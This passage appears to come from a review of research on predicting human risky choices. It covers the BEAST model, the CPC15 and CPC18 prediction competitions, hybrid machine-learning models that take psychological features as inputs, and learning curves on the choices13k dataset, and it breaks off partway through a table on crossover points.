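The organisers also published their own model, BEAST. They had noticed that people mostly chose the option with the higher expected value, and that four tendencies accounted for nearly all the exceptions. In BEAST a person prefers option A to option B if

[BEV_A − BEV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of an option's expected value. When the description gives the probabilities, BEV equals the expected value. When option B's probabilities are unknown, its BEV is mostly an average of A's expected value and the expected value B would have if all its outcomes were equally likely. A small weight on B's worst outcome makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. With feedback, each payoff observed from B moves the estimate a twentieth of the way towards that payoff.

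ST is the average of one to three mental simulations. In each simulation, the person uses one of four sampling tools to draw a payoff for each option:

- The unbiased tool draws from the described probabilities, using the same luck for both options. A draw at the 80th percentile of A comes with a draw at the 80th percentile of B. After feedback starts, the tool instead recalls what both options paid in a random earlier trial.
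- The uniform tool treats all of an option's outcomes as equally likely. A 1% chance of 101 then comes up half the time if there is only one other outcome, so rare events get too much weight.
- The pessimistic tool takes each option's worst payoff. It does so only if a gain is possible and the two worst payoffs are not too similar, and otherwise works like the uniform tool.
- The sign tool draws as the unbiased tool does, but then replaces every gain with the same large gain and every loss with the same large loss. Only the chances of winning and losing matter.

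The last three tools are biased, and people use them less as they gain experience. The chance that a simulation uses one of them is

β / (β + 1 + t^θ)

where t is the number of trials with feedback so far, β is the person's initial tendency to use biased tools and θ is sensitivity to feedback. With β = 1.3 and θ = 0.5, the chance falls from 57% before feedback to 20% at the 25th choice. The person then relies mostly on a few remembered trials, which rarely include a rare payoff. That is how one model can produce too much weight on rare events at first and too little later on.

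The error e is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. It is absent when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, since people seldom get such problems wrong. The error also helps explain why loss aversion disappears at low stakes, where the error is large compared with the payoffs.

BEAST has six parameters, and each sets the upper end of a range from which simulated people get their individual values. The predicted choice rate for an option is the share of simulated people who choose it.

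In one of the 30 chosen problems, students chose between a sure 30 shekels and a gamble with an even chance of winning 50 or losing 1. The gamble's expected value is 24.5, so the sure option starts with an advantage of 5.5. The table shows which outcomes each tool can draw and how often a person with β = 1.3 uses it before feedback.

| Tool | Chance of use | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
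| Unbiased | 43% | 30 | 50 or −1 |
| Uniform | 19% | 30 | 50 or −1 |
| Pessimistic | 19% | 30 | −1 |
| Sign | 19% | 51 | 51 or −51 |

The sign tool uses 51 because that is the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the problem. Suppose a person runs three simulations. The sure option gives 30 each time, and the gamble gives 50, 50 and −1. The gamble's average is 33, 3 more than the sure option's. If the error is −2, the total is 5.5 − 3 − 2 = 0.5, and the person takes the sure 30. If the third draw had also been 50, the total would have been −16.5 and the person would have gambled.

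BEAST predicts that roughly 20% will take the gamble before feedback, averaged over the fitted range of people, and the observed rate was 23%. Both the pessimistic tool and the sign tool favour the sure option here, so the model predicts more gambling as people use them less. With feedback, the students' rate rose to about 35%.

### The results of CPC15

Twenty-five teams submitted models. Fourteen resembled BEAST, three were versions of prospect theory, seven used machine learning or other statistical methods, and one was a model of memory. The 12 highest-ranked models were all variants of BEAST.

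BEAST had an error of 0.0098 on the 60 test problems, which corresponds to an ENO of 12.07. The winning model, by Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen, had an error of 0.0089 and an ENO of 13.51. It lowers BEAST's predicted choice rates for options with many outcomes or unknown probabilities when the payoffs are far apart, and raises them when the payoffs are close together. When Erev and colleagues resampled the test problems, 12 other entries did not differ significantly from the winner.

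These ENOs are well below prospect theory's 81 in 2010, even though the raw errors are similar. The difference comes from the noise floor, which made up about 80% of prospect theory's error in 2010. In CPC15, 80 students faced each test problem and made five choices each in every block. The published errors and ENOs imply a noise floor of about 0.0013, which leaves 0.0085 as BEAST's own error, about four times that of prospect theory in 2010. BEAST was tested on a much wider range of problems, so the comparison does not show that it is a worse theory.

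*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations and the Potential Benefit* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) treats CPC15 as evidence against prospect theory's basic assumptions. It adds that a wider competition in 2018 reinforced CPC15's findings, and that citations of the original prospect theory papers kept rising at least through 2025. But CPC15 included ambiguity, feedback and gambles with many outcomes, which the original theory did not cover. In the 2010 description track, where every gamble had two outcomes and known probabilities, prospect theory predicted better than anything else.

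The dominance of BEAST's variants is also limited evidence for BEAST, because every entrant could start from it and a small improvement was almost certain to rank well. BEAST also took more from the data than its six parameters suggest. The organisers designed its tools after seeing the results of all 90 training problems, and they acknowledge that they included some details only to capture those results. This design work did carry over to new problems, since the error rose only from 0.0073 to 0.0098.

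Four of the seven statistical entries finished at the bottom of the competition. Two others were not significantly worse than the winner, and both used inputs based on psychological theory. The organisers suspected that the choice of inputs explained the difference.

### Psychological Forest: the same algorithms with different inputs

Plonsky, Erev and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Forest*, tested that suspicion after the competition. They trained standard algorithms on the 90 training problems and scored them on the 60 test problems, using three different sets of inputs. The first contained the raw parameters of each problem. The second contained four simple comparisons between the options: the differences in expected value, standard deviation, lowest payoff and highest payoff. The third contained 13 psychological features derived from BEAST, such as how much more often one option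 pays better than the other.

For the choice between a sure 30 and an even chance of 50 or −1, the raw inputs include 30, 50, 0.5 and −1. The simple comparisons include an expected-value difference of −5.5 and a lowest-payoff difference of −31. A decision tree splits on one input at a time, so it would need many splits to approximate an expected value from the raw numbers. If the expected-value difference is itself an input, one split separates out the problems where the gamble has the higher expected value.

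The table gives the errors, multiplied by 100, for the random forest and three other methods. The support vector machine predicts from a problem's similarity to selected training examples, and the nearest-neighbour method averages the choice rates of the five most similar training problems. The neural network has a single layer of three units.

| Inputs | Random forest | Support vector machine | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
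|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw parameters | 6.13 | 5.52 | 7.39 | 7.15 |
| Simple comparisons | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| Raw and simple | 1.42 | 1.72 | 4.80 | 4.72 |
| Psychological features | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| All three sets | 0.87 | 1.01 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

In the same analysis, BEAST had an error of 0.99 and the competition winner 0.88. With raw parameters, the best version of each type of algorithm had an error between 5.5 and 7.4, while always predicting one half gave an error of 7.62. Larger neural networks did worse than this constant prediction, with errors of up to 10.4. Ninety problems were far too few for these algorithms to learn how payoffs and probabilities combine.

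Most of the improvement required little psychology. The four simple comparisons cut the random forest's error from 6.13 to 1.56, about nine-tenths of the way to its error with the psychological features. Plonsky and colleagues call these comparisons naive because most people modelling choices would try them without knowing any psychological theory. Still, the best model without psychological features had an error 61% higher than the winner's. How much credit theory deserves for the result depends on whether expected value counts as a theory.

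Adding the raw parameters to the simple comparisons helped the random forest slightly but nearly tripled the neural network's error, from 1.75 to 4.80. The raw parameters contain all the information in the comparisons, so the network lost none. The increase reflects the high variance of a model with only 90 problems to learn from.

The random forest with all three sets of inputs had an error of 0.87, almost the same as the winner's, and its lead over BEAST was not statistically significant. When Plonsky and colleagues added BEAST's prediction as another input, the error fell to 0.70, and the forest became the first model to beat BEAST significantly on these data. Given the noise floor of CPC15, an error of 0.70 corresponds to an ENO of about 18, compared with 12 for BEAST. Some of BEAST's errors were regular enough for the forest to correct after training on 90 examples. Other researchers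 later trained neural networks on BEAST's simulated choices.

Plonsky and colleagues also used the forest to test parts of the theory separately. They gave it only the psychological features, removed one group at a time and measured the error again. Without the expected-value features, the error rose from 0.98 to 1.68, and without the features for how often each option pays better, it rose to 1.55. Removing the features for equal weighting, payoff signs or pessimism raised it only to between 1.04 and 1.11, and removing the feature that marks a clearly better option lowered it to 0.94. Much of BEAST's complexity therefore adds little to its average accuracy, although the organisers point out that the model needs those parts to reproduce the 14 anomalies.

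These scores are weaker evidence than a competition entry would be. The researchers already had the test results, and they compared 11 versions of the algorithms on six combinations of inputs, so the best score is probably partly due to luck. The gap between raw and theory-based inputs is much too large for luck to explain, and it appeared with every type of algorithm. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, independently took the same approach to the CPC15 problems and also considered psychological features essential. But Plonsky and colleagues' networks had at most 12 units and used the software's default settings. They report that tuning the settings led to very similar conclusions, but with no more than 90 training problems, they could not show how quickly the algorithms would improve with more data.

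## The 2018 competition and theory as an input to machine learning

A random forest that used BEAST's prediction as an input beat BEAST on the CPC15 problems, but its developers had already seen the test results. The 2018 competition, CPC18, tested the same idea on problems that nobody had seen. A hybrid model won, a purely psychological model performed almost as well, and the only entry built without behavioural theory finished 16th out of 20.

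### The problems and the entries

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the 2018 competition. The organisers kept CPC15's format but allowed both options to have up to ten outcomes. The 210 training problems were the 150 from CPC15 and 60 new ones. Another 60 formed the test set, which the organisers published the day after entries closed. About 120 people faced each test problem.

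Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted a model. Teams could build on two published baselines. BEAST.sd is a revision of BEAST in which people choose less randomly when a problem looks easy and more randomly when it is complex. Psychological Forest is the random forest that Plonsky and colleagues had developed on CPC15, adapted to the new problems.

| Rank | Model | Error × 100 | ENO |
|---|---|---|---|
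| 1 | Gradient boosting with Psychological Forest's inputs | 0.569 | 23.7 |
| 2 | BEAST.sd with adjustable weights | 0.589 | 22.7 |
| Baseline | Psychological Forest | 0.663 | 19.8 |
| Baseline | BEAST.sd | 0.702 | 18.5 |
| 15 | BEAST.sd with an aversion to options with many outcomes | 0.823 | 15.4 |
| 16 | Entry without behavioural theory | about 0.83 | 15.2 |

The last error is an estimate from the entry's published ENO.

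David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson and three colleagues submitted the winning model. It adds up the outputs of 978 small decision trees, each scaled down to about 1% of its full correction. The team chose the settings with an automated search, whereas Psychological Forest used the software's defaults. The improvement from 0.663 to 0.569 may therefore be due as much to tuning as to the change of algorithm.

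The runner-up contains no machine learning. BEAST weights expected value and the mental simulations equally, an assumption Agassi and Plonsky call rather arbitrary. The runner-up instead lets the weights depend on whether people get feedback and whether they could lose money. Four other entries in the top eight also relaxed this assumption.

The winner led the runner-up by 0.020 (times 100), and resampling the test problems gave the organisers a 95% confidence interval of −0.135 to 0.175 for that lead. Fourteen entries did not predict significantly worse than the winner. Because the interval narrows with the square root of the number of problems, confirming a lead of 0.020 would take about 60 times as many, or 3,600.

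The entry without behavioural theory predicted significantly worse than the winner, but it scored almost the same as the 15th entry, a version of BEAST, and far better than the CPC15 algorithms that had only raw parameters, whose errors were above 5. The organisers do not describe this entry's inputs, which might have included expected values. A single entry is also weak evidence about what machine learning can do without theory.

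### Insights and foresights

Plonsky and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theoretical input to a learning algorithm. An insight expresses one behavioural tendency, while a foresight is a whole theory's numerical prediction for the choice problem.

In the earlier choice between a sure 30 shekels and an even chance of winning 50 or losing 1, one insight is the difference in how often each option pays better, which is zero because the gamble pays better half the time. The foresight is BEAST's predicted choice rate, roughly 0.20 before feedback. With only the insights, the algorithm has to learn from data how the tendencies combine. Adding the foresight gives it one researcher's answer.

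Earlier research gave some reason to expect foresights to add nothing. The organisers cite a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, identified the characteristics they thought mattered, and predicted survival times. A statistical formula that combined these characteristics predicted survival far better than the pathologists did. Adding the pathologists' overall predictions to the formula did not always improve it.

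All seven hybrid entries in CPC18 nevertheless used both kinds of input, BEAST's prediction and the insights. To check whether they needed both, the organisers retrained Psychological Forest and the winning model with one kind missing. One version left out only BEAST's prediction, and the other left out the 16 insights but kept that prediction and the 14 raw dimensions of the problem. Removing either kind made both algorithms predict worse, sometimes much worse, and the organisers concluded that a successful theory's prediction was especially valuable.

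The test slightly favoured the full models because the organisers kept the settings chosen for the full set of inputs. It also does not separate the effect of psychology from that of arithmetic, because the 16 insights include simple comparisons such as the difference in expected value, which had produced most of the forest's improvement in CPC15.

The organisers repeated the exercise on two earlier competitions about two-player games, each with 120 training games and 120 test games. The first player either stays out, which fixes both payoffs, or goes in and lets the second player's choice decide them. The insights were the predictions of seven simple strategies, such as maximising the players' joint payoff. The foresight was the prediction of a published baseline that mixes those strategies. The table gives errors multiplied by 100.

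| Model | First players | Second players |
|---|---|---|
| Published baseline alone | 0.853 | 0.415 |
| Competition winner | 0.735 | 0.346 |
| Forest with insights and foresight | 0.693 | 0.400 |
| Forest without the foresight | 0.768 | 0.462 |
| Forest without the insights | 0.985 | 0.735 |

The full hybrid beat every entry in the first-player competition and would have tied for fifth in the second-player competition. In these games, the insights mattered more than the foresight. Without the insights, the forest predicted worse than the baseline, by 15% for first players and 77% for second players, even though it had the baseline's prediction as an input. With a small training set, a learning algorithm can therefore predict worse than the theory it starts from.

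### Which theory to use as an input

All seven hybrids in CPC18 took their foresight from BEAST or a close variant. The organisers then tested whether other theories would have worked equally well. They used only choices made before feedback in problems with known probabilities, the setting that classical theories address. They fitted each classical theory to 182 problems and tested it on 48. BEAST kept the parameters they had fitted to all the training data, including choices with feedback.

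Besides BEAST and two versions of cumulative prospect theory, the researchers tested two theories that don't use weighted averages. Under decision by sampling, a person compares payoffs and probabilities one pair at a time, drawing partly on examples from memory, and picks the option that wins more comparisons. Under the priority heuristic, a person compares the worst payoffs, then their probabilities, then the best payoffs and their probabilities, and stops at the first large difference.

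The organisers scored each theory's own predictions, then gave those predictions to a random forest along with the problem's 12 raw parameters.

| Theory | Error × 100, alone | ENO, alone | Error × 100, as a feature | ENO, as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 1.00 | 15.24 | 0.92 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory, smooth choice rule | 1.98 | 7.24 | 1.90 | 7.57 |
| Prospect theory, all-or-nothing | 14.06 | 0.97 | 2.32 | 6.13 |
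| Decision by sampling | 4.34 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 4.51 |
| Priority heuristic | 23.78 | 0.57 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

Every theory did better as a feature than alone. The two that gained most predict that everyone will choose the same option in a given problem, and the forest can learn what choice rate usually goes with each prediction. A theory is useful as a feature if its predictions distinguish problems with different choice rates. As the organisers point out, one minus BEAST's prediction would be just as useful an input as the prediction itself, though it would be a terrible forecast. They do not report a forest without any theory in this comparison, so the table does not show how much the weaker theories contributed.

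With 182 training problems, the forest could not make up for a weaker theory. Even with prospect theory's prediction as an input, its error was about twice that of BEAST alone. Adding more theories did not necessarily help either. One entrant added predictions from several versions of prospect theory and regret theory to Psychological Forest's inputs, and the error was 0.749, compared with 0.663 for the original.

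The organisers suggest that BEAST predicts better than prospect theory because it does not assume that people understand and believe the description of a gamble. The comparison can't establish this because the theories also differ in other ways. BEAST simulates a population of people with different parameters, while the organisers gave prospect theory one set of parameter values for everyone. Their version of prospect theory's choice rule also lacks the adjustment for the spread of payoffs that the successful 2010 version had.

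BEAST's lead also depends on which problems are tested. In 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models across 19 datasets and found that a version of prospect theory performed best, but they left out BEAST because it has no formula that standard methods can fit. Agassi and Plonsky included BEAST in a comparison on 15 of those datasets, using 1,565 problems in which each option had at most two outcomes. They also tested AdaBEAST, a more flexible version that can use some of the biased tools more often than others.

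When the models predicted new choices by people in the training data, BEAST did poorly on problems that involved only gains, and AdaBEAST ranked tenth. AdaBEAST ranked fifth on problems that mixed gains and losses, and prospect theory was significantly better on those. When the models predicted choices by people outside the training data, BEAST and AdaBEAST were both in the top three on the mixed problems and did not differ significantly from prospect theory.

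Agassi and Plonsky found that AdaBEAST beat all 58 models on the only two datasets whose problems researchers had selected entirely at random. They take this as a sign that BEAST suits broad samples of problems, while prospect theory does better on problems that experimenters design by hand. However, one of the two datasets came from CPC15, and BEAST's developers had used CPC15 data to build the model.

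In CPC18, the winning model's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. Plonsky and colleagues argue that BEAST's main mechanisms can therefore explain almost all of the winner's predictions, even though the winner's 978 trees are hard to interpret. But that correlation leaves about 7% of the variance in the winner's predictions unexplained. If those predictions vary roughly as much as the choice rates in CPC15 did, the two models typically differ by about seven percentage points, nearly as much as the winner's typical error. BEAST can explain the broad pattern in the winner's predictions, but not the corrections that made the winner more accurate.

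### Predicting individual people

CPC18 also had a track on predicting individuals' choices. The call for entries in Decision Science News contrasted predicting a population's behaviour in an unfamiliar problem with predicting one person's behaviour in a familiar problem. The organisers picked 30 people at random from one of the new experiments and withheld each person's choices in five problems. Entrants could see each person's choices in 25 other problems, and the choices of at least 90 other people in each of those five problems.

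The organisers expected machine learning to depend less on theory here, because the training data were effectively much larger. However, the best predictor was a baseline that used neither machine learning nor theory. It predicted the average of everyone else's choices in the same problem and had an error of 9.399 (times 100), which none of the 12 entries beat. The winning entry predicted almost the same average and had an error of 9.405. A factorisation machine, a method that online shops use to recommend products, had an error of 9.630. Another entry, which combined the average with a measure of how often the person chose the option with the higher expected value in other problems, had an error of 9.706.

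BEAST had little to add because the best model in the population track had an ENO of about 24 people, and entrants here could average the choices of at least 90. Optimally combining the model's predictions with those averages would have lowered the expected error by only about 0.03 on the same scale, far too little to detect with 30 people and five problems each. Most of the remaining error came from differences between people and from chance in each person's few choices. The data on 25 other problems could in principle have helped predict the differences between people, but no entrant used them successfully.

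The extra data in this track were mostly other people's answers to the test problems. An average of those answers gives no prediction for a new problem, so this track does not show what happens as the number of problems grows.

### Competitions as a remedy for conformity

In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) use CPC15 and CPC18 to argue that journals should change how they evaluate research. They argue that reviewers favour papers based on the reviewers' own working assumptions, so researchers keep refining familiar theories even where different assumptions would predict better. In research on risky choice, the familiar assumptions come from prospect theory.

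They illustrate the problem with a game. Each player chooses between a safe gamble that pays 7 or 1 and a risky one that pays 20 or 0. A player has an even chance of the higher payoff if two other players make the same choice, and otherwise gets the lower payoff. Players would do best if they all chose the risky gamble, which would then pay 10 on average, compared with 4 if they all chose the safe one. But when their choices differ, the safe gamble pays 1 and the risky one pays 0, so players who learn from their payoffs gradually shift to the safe gamble. In simulations of three learning models, the chance of getting 20 fell sharply when the number of players rose from one to three.

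Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. Erev and colleagues describe a study in which people chose between two buttons, one of which was better for 60 trials and worse for the next 40. Groups of three that decided by majority, and penalised members who disagreed, chose the better button 79% of the time at first, compared with 63% for individuals. After the change, the groups chose the better button 37% of the time, compared with 54% for individuals.

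A prediction competition changes the incentives, because a researcher gains only by not being outperformed. Under that rule, everyone should choose the risky gamble, and in the simulations the chance that at least one player gets 20 rises with the number of players. Part of that rise comes simply from having more players. If everyone takes the risky gamble, the probability that at least one player gets 20 is 0.875 with three players and 0.999 with ten.

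Erev and colleagues propose that editors sometimes accept a paper on condition that its authors organise a competition on the same prediction task. They recognise that an accurate but opaque algorithm might win and teach psychologists little. In a second contest, judges could therefore read a one-page description of each model and work out what it would predict.

The entries in CPC18 fit this argument only partly. They departed from prospect theory, but mostly towards BEAST. Of the 15 best entries, nine were psychological models that modified BEAST.sd, and six were hybrids that used BEAST or a close variant. A published model that already predicts well, as BEAST had in CPC15, gives entrants a new safe option. Erev helped to develop BEAST and to organise both competitions, so the assumptions that entrants converged on were largely the organisers' own.

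Harman, Yu and colleagues, who had entered CPC15, had made a similar complaint about it in their 2021 paper, *How to Use a Multicriteria Comparison Procedure to Improve Modeling Competitions*. They blamed the lack of variety on the single criterion of accuracy and the rule that a model had to reproduce all 14 anomalies before it could compete. No earlier model could do that, but BEAST could, and entrants were free to copy it. At least two teams withdrew because their models did not meet the rule, and several major theories of decision-making had no entry.

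Harman and colleagues submitted a model that used BEAST for the five choices before feedback and a memory model for the 20 choices after it. It came second, and its performance did not differ significantly from the winner's. The result therefore gave no clear reason to prefer BEAST's account of learning from feedback.

They propose ranking models on several criteria, including parsimony and psychological plausibility, and choosing the one that beats every other model on most of them. That might attract more varied entries. But independent judges would have to score some of the criteria, which would bring back the subjective judgement that Erev and colleagues want competitions to replace.

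Small test sets are a more basic obstacle to the proposal. CPC18's 60 problems were enough to show that some models predicted worse than the winner, but not to choose among the best 15. A journal that rewarded first place in a competition of that size would be rewarding luck to a considerable extent. Testing on 3,600 problems in the same way would take 14,400 people instead of 240, although fewer people could face each problem. There is a stronger case for using competitions to expose models that fit old data but fail on new problems.

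### Why the two competitions do not isolate dataset size

A version of BEAST won with 90 training problems, and a hybrid won with 210. One would expect this if learned models gain more from data, but other things changed besides the number of problems.

| | CPC15 | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 90 | 210 |
| Options that could have more than two outcomes | One | Both |
| People per test problem | 80 | About 120 |
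| Models published for entrants to build on | BEAST | BEAST.sd and Psychological Forest |
| ENO of the published BEAST model | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| ENO of the winner | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The ENO of the published BEAST model rose by about half. A theory with so few parameters should gain little from 120 more training problems, so most of that rise probably came from the revision of BEAST, test problems that were easier to predict, or both. The same changes could explain much of the winner's improvement. Unlike entrants in 2015, those in 2018 could also read the results of CPC15 and copy a working hybrid.

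The hybrid's advantage also did not clearly grow. On CPC15, after training on 90 problems, the forest with BEAST's prediction had 29% less error than BEAST. In CPC18, it had only 6% less error than BEAST.sd. The smaller gap does not show that more data hurt the hybrid, because BEAST.sd was a stronger baseline than BEAST and the forest still used the original BEAST's prediction.

The entries are also not a fair sample of methods. In a survey after the competition, people who had worked on the population track reported trying about 13 models each on average. Entrants probably dropped many that did worse than the published baselines, including some without any theory. The comparison between theory-free models and the others at 210 problems therefore depends on the one theory-free model that someone chose to submit.

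To isolate the effect of dataset size, researchers would have to train the same models on increasingly large random subsets of one dataset and score them all on the same held-out problems. CPC18 has at most 210 problems for training. Bourgin and colleagues, who include all five members of the winning team, judged both competition datasets too small to fully train or evaluate flexible models.

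## Error against number of problems in the choices13k dataset

Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 choice problems, about 60 times as many as CPC18 entrants had for training. The dataset is large enough to isolate the effect of dataset size. A neural network with no built-in theory predicts poorly after training on 1% of these problems, but when trained on thousands it predicts better than prospect theory and BEAST.

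### The problems and the participants

The researchers drew the problems at random from about 100,000 they had generated with the CPC15 algorithm. The dataset therefore covers the same space of problems, including gambles with many outcomes, correlated payoffs and hidden probabilities. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person completed 16 problems with feedback and four without, for $0.75 plus a tenth of the winnings from one randomly selected problem. The researchers excluded people who picked the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials, which left an average of 16 people per problem.

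Bourgin and colleagues count 242,879 judgments in choices13k. Each judgment is probably one person's block of five choices, because *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) counts more than a million single decisions in the same data. If so, choices13k has about 1.2 million choices, ten times as many as the repeated track of 2010. Counting each judgment as one choice would give only twice as many.

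In 2021, Peterson and colleagues analysed 9,831 of the problems. According to *A Random Rule Model* (2026), which uses the same selection, this excludes problems with hidden probabilities and problems without feedback. The first restriction is hard to avoid, since the formulas of expected utility and prospect theory need the probabilities. The second makes the choice rates more precise, because each rate for a feedback problem is based on more answers. But the rates then include choices people made after seeing earlier payoffs, which may account for some of prospect theory's error on these data.

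*From Predictive Algorithms* describes the selection differently, as problems with neither hidden probabilities nor correlated payoffs. Its 8,831 training and 1,000 test problems also total 9,831, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

### Error from 104 to 10,405 problems

Bourgin and colleagues set aside 20% of the 13,006 problems for testing and trained networks on 1% to 100% of the rest. They repeated this ten times with different splits. The table covers only the networks that started from random weights, not those first trained to imitate BEAST. Its last two columns depend on an estimate of the noise floor, explained below.

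| Training problems | MSE | MSE minus a floor of 0.0084 | Typical error in the choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 (1%) | 0.039 | 0.0306 | 17 percentage points |
| 416 (4%) | 0.020 | 0.0116 | 11 percentage points |
| 10,405 (100%) | 0.00947 | 0.0011 | 3 percentage points |

The value for 416 problems is partly inferred. The article reports a reduction from 0.020 to 0.0138 at that size but does not identify the network with the higher error. It must be the network that started from random weights, because the other had already reached 0.016 with 104 problems.

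With 104 problems, the network did little better than predicting the same rate for every problem. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) reports that this constant prediction gives an error of 0.0488 on the 9,831-problem selection.

If the error followed a power law, falling in proportion to n^(−α), the two ends of the curve would give

α = ln(0.039 / 0.00947) / ln(100) = 0.31

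That decline is slow, though similar to the fastest that researchers have measured for deep networks on language and images. But part of each error is the noise floor, which training cannot remove. Bourgin and colleagues report neither a noise floor nor an exponent, so the estimates below are not theirs.

The CPC18 scores give a value for the variance between people. Rearranging the ENO formula gives MSD = S²/ENO + S²/n, where n is the number of people per problem. Plonsky and colleagues scored BEAST and prospect theory on the same people's choices before feedback, so subtracting BEAST's equation from prospect theory's removes S²/n:

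S² = (0.0198 − 0.0100) / (1/7.24 − 1/15.24) = 0.135

If people on Mechanical Turk differ from one another as much as those in CPC18 did, the floor with 16 people is 0.135/16 = 0.0084. Subtracting it from both ends of the learning curve gives

α = ln(0.0306 / 0.0011) / ln(100) ≈ 0.7

The middle point, at 416 problems, supports an error floor of about 0.0084. With this floor subtracted, the exponent is 0.70 between 104 and 416 problems and 0.74 between 416 and 10,405, so a single power law fits the whole curve fairly well. Without a floor, the exponent drops from 0.48 in the first range to 0.23 in the second.

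The exponent is still uncertain because the network's final error is so close to the floor. The CPC18 scores for all problems, including those with feedback, imply a variance of only 0.112, which would put the floor at 0.0070 and the exponent at 0.56. The 2019 article also lists an error of 0.0091 for its best network in a separate comparison. Using that error with the higher floor would raise the exponent to about 0.8.

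Ignoring the floor would make forecasts much too low. With α = 0.31, the forecast for ten times as many problems is an error of 0.0047, little more than half the error a perfect model would have with 16 people per problem. With the floor included, the forecast is 0.0086. Doubling the number of problems would still remove nearly 40% of the network's own error, but the measured error would barely change.

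Other algorithms also improved with the extra problems, but by different amounts. The next table compares their errors on choices13k with those of the same types of algorithm on CPC15. Errors are multiplied by 100, and all the algorithms had only the raw description of each problem.

| Algorithm | CPC15, 90 training problems | choices13k, 10,405 training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 7.15 | 2.27 |
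| Support vector machine | 5.52 | 2.16 |
| Random forest | 6.13 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 7.39 | 1.03 |
| Sparse neural network | – | 0.91 |

The columns differ partly because the choice rates in choices13k lie closer to one half, which lowers errors regardless of training. A constant guess has an error of about 4.9 there and 7.6 on CPC15. The ranking of the methods is more informative. Prospect theory has an error of about 2.0 on the 9,831-problem selection. With 10,405 problems, random forests and neural networks had caught up with it, but nearest neighbours and the support vector machine probably had not.

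The sparse network, which also produced the learning curve, starts with only some of the possible connections between units. Training repeatedly replaces the weakest connections with random new ones. The final network had fewer than 10,000 weights, about a tenth as many as the best ordinary network. Its lower error suggests that data were still scarce at this size. Bourgin and colleagues chose its design from about 20,000 combinations of settings. They describe one best design for all their tasks, so a network tuned specifically for 104 problems might have had lower error at that end of the curve.

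### Relaxing one assumption at a time

A learning curve does not show which of a theory's assumptions limit its accuracy. To find out, Peterson and colleagues kept the equations of the classic theories but let neural networks learn the functions inside them. For utility, they trained a network to find the function that best predicts people's choices, instead of assuming a formula such as x^0.89.

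The researchers ordered the models by how flexible they are. In the table, x_A and p_A are the lists of payoffs and probabilities of gamble A.

| Class | Formula | What the networks can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) pᵢ | Any utility function |
| Neural prospect theory | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) π(pᵢ) | Any utility function and any weighting of probabilities |
| Value-based | V(A) = f(x_A, p_A) | Any way of valuing a gamble by itself |
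| Context-dependent | P(A) = g(x_A, p_A, x_B, p_B) | Any relation between the two gambles and the choice rate |

The first three classes turn values into choice rates with the smooth rule from the 2010 version of prospect theory, with a single constant in place of μ/D. Each class contains the ones above it as special cases, so if a broader class predicts better with enough data, the assumption it drops must be wrong for these choices.

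Context-dependent models remove a strong restriction of value-based models. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B and 60% choose B over C. The odds are 1.5 in both cases, and in a value-based model they multiply, so the odds of choosing A over C must be 2.25, a choice rate of 69%. A context-dependent model can predict any rate for A against C, even one below 50%. Its network, g, is an ordinary neural network without any psychological structure.

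Peterson and colleagues trained each model on about 9,000 problems, tested it on about 1,000 others, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. They report preference accuracy for three of the four classes. *A Random Rule Model* repeats the procedure and reports an MSE for all four.

| Model | Preference accuracy, 2021 | MSE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | 81.41% | 0.0222 |
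| Neural cumulative prospect theory | – | 0.0215 |
| Neural prospect theory | 82.33% | 0.0206 |
| Value-based | – | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent | 84.81% | 0.0134 |

The biggest improvement in both studies came from letting the model compare the two gambles. In the 2026 repetition, this cut the error by 30%. Peterson and colleagues found that going from prospect theory to value-based models helped more than going from expected utility to prospect theory. In the repetition, the two steps helped about equally.

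Preference accuracy was only 3.4 percentage points higher for the context-dependent network than for neural expected utility, while MSE was about 40% lower. Even expected utility usually predicts which gamble the majority will choose. Its main weakness on these problems is predicting the size of that majority.

Peterson and colleagues treated the context-dependent network as an estimate of the best achievable performance. Later results suggest this estimate was too pessimistic. In *A Random Rule Model*, gradient boosting with summary statistics such as expected values and standard deviations as inputs reached an error of 0.0096, well below the network's 0.0134. The repetition tuned only the networks' learning rate, so a better network might have closed much of that gap.

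The 2021 study then looked for the kind of context that mattered. It used models of the form

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ; c₁) π(pᵢ; c₂)

in which c₁ and c₂ contain extra information about the problem. When the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, the predictions improved only slightly. When it could also depend on the payoffs of the competing gamble, they improved markedly. Letting the weight of a probability depend on the other probabilities added little. Giving both functions all the information did not help further, which Peterson and colleagues attribute to the doubled number of parameters.

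Some existing theories also include context effects, and BEAST is the most accurate of them. Others performed no better than prospect theory, and neither did any of the 21 further theories the researchers tested. They got similar results with another 1,000 problems and new participants.

### Where the curves cross

Psychological theories predicted choices better than machine learning models on small samples, but the models overtook them on large ones. Peterson and colleagues describe these reversals in general terms or as shares of the data, so their descriptions give only bounds on the crossover points.

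| Model that leads on small samples | Model that overtakes it | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a classic utility function | Neural expected utility | No later than about 2,200–2,500 problems |
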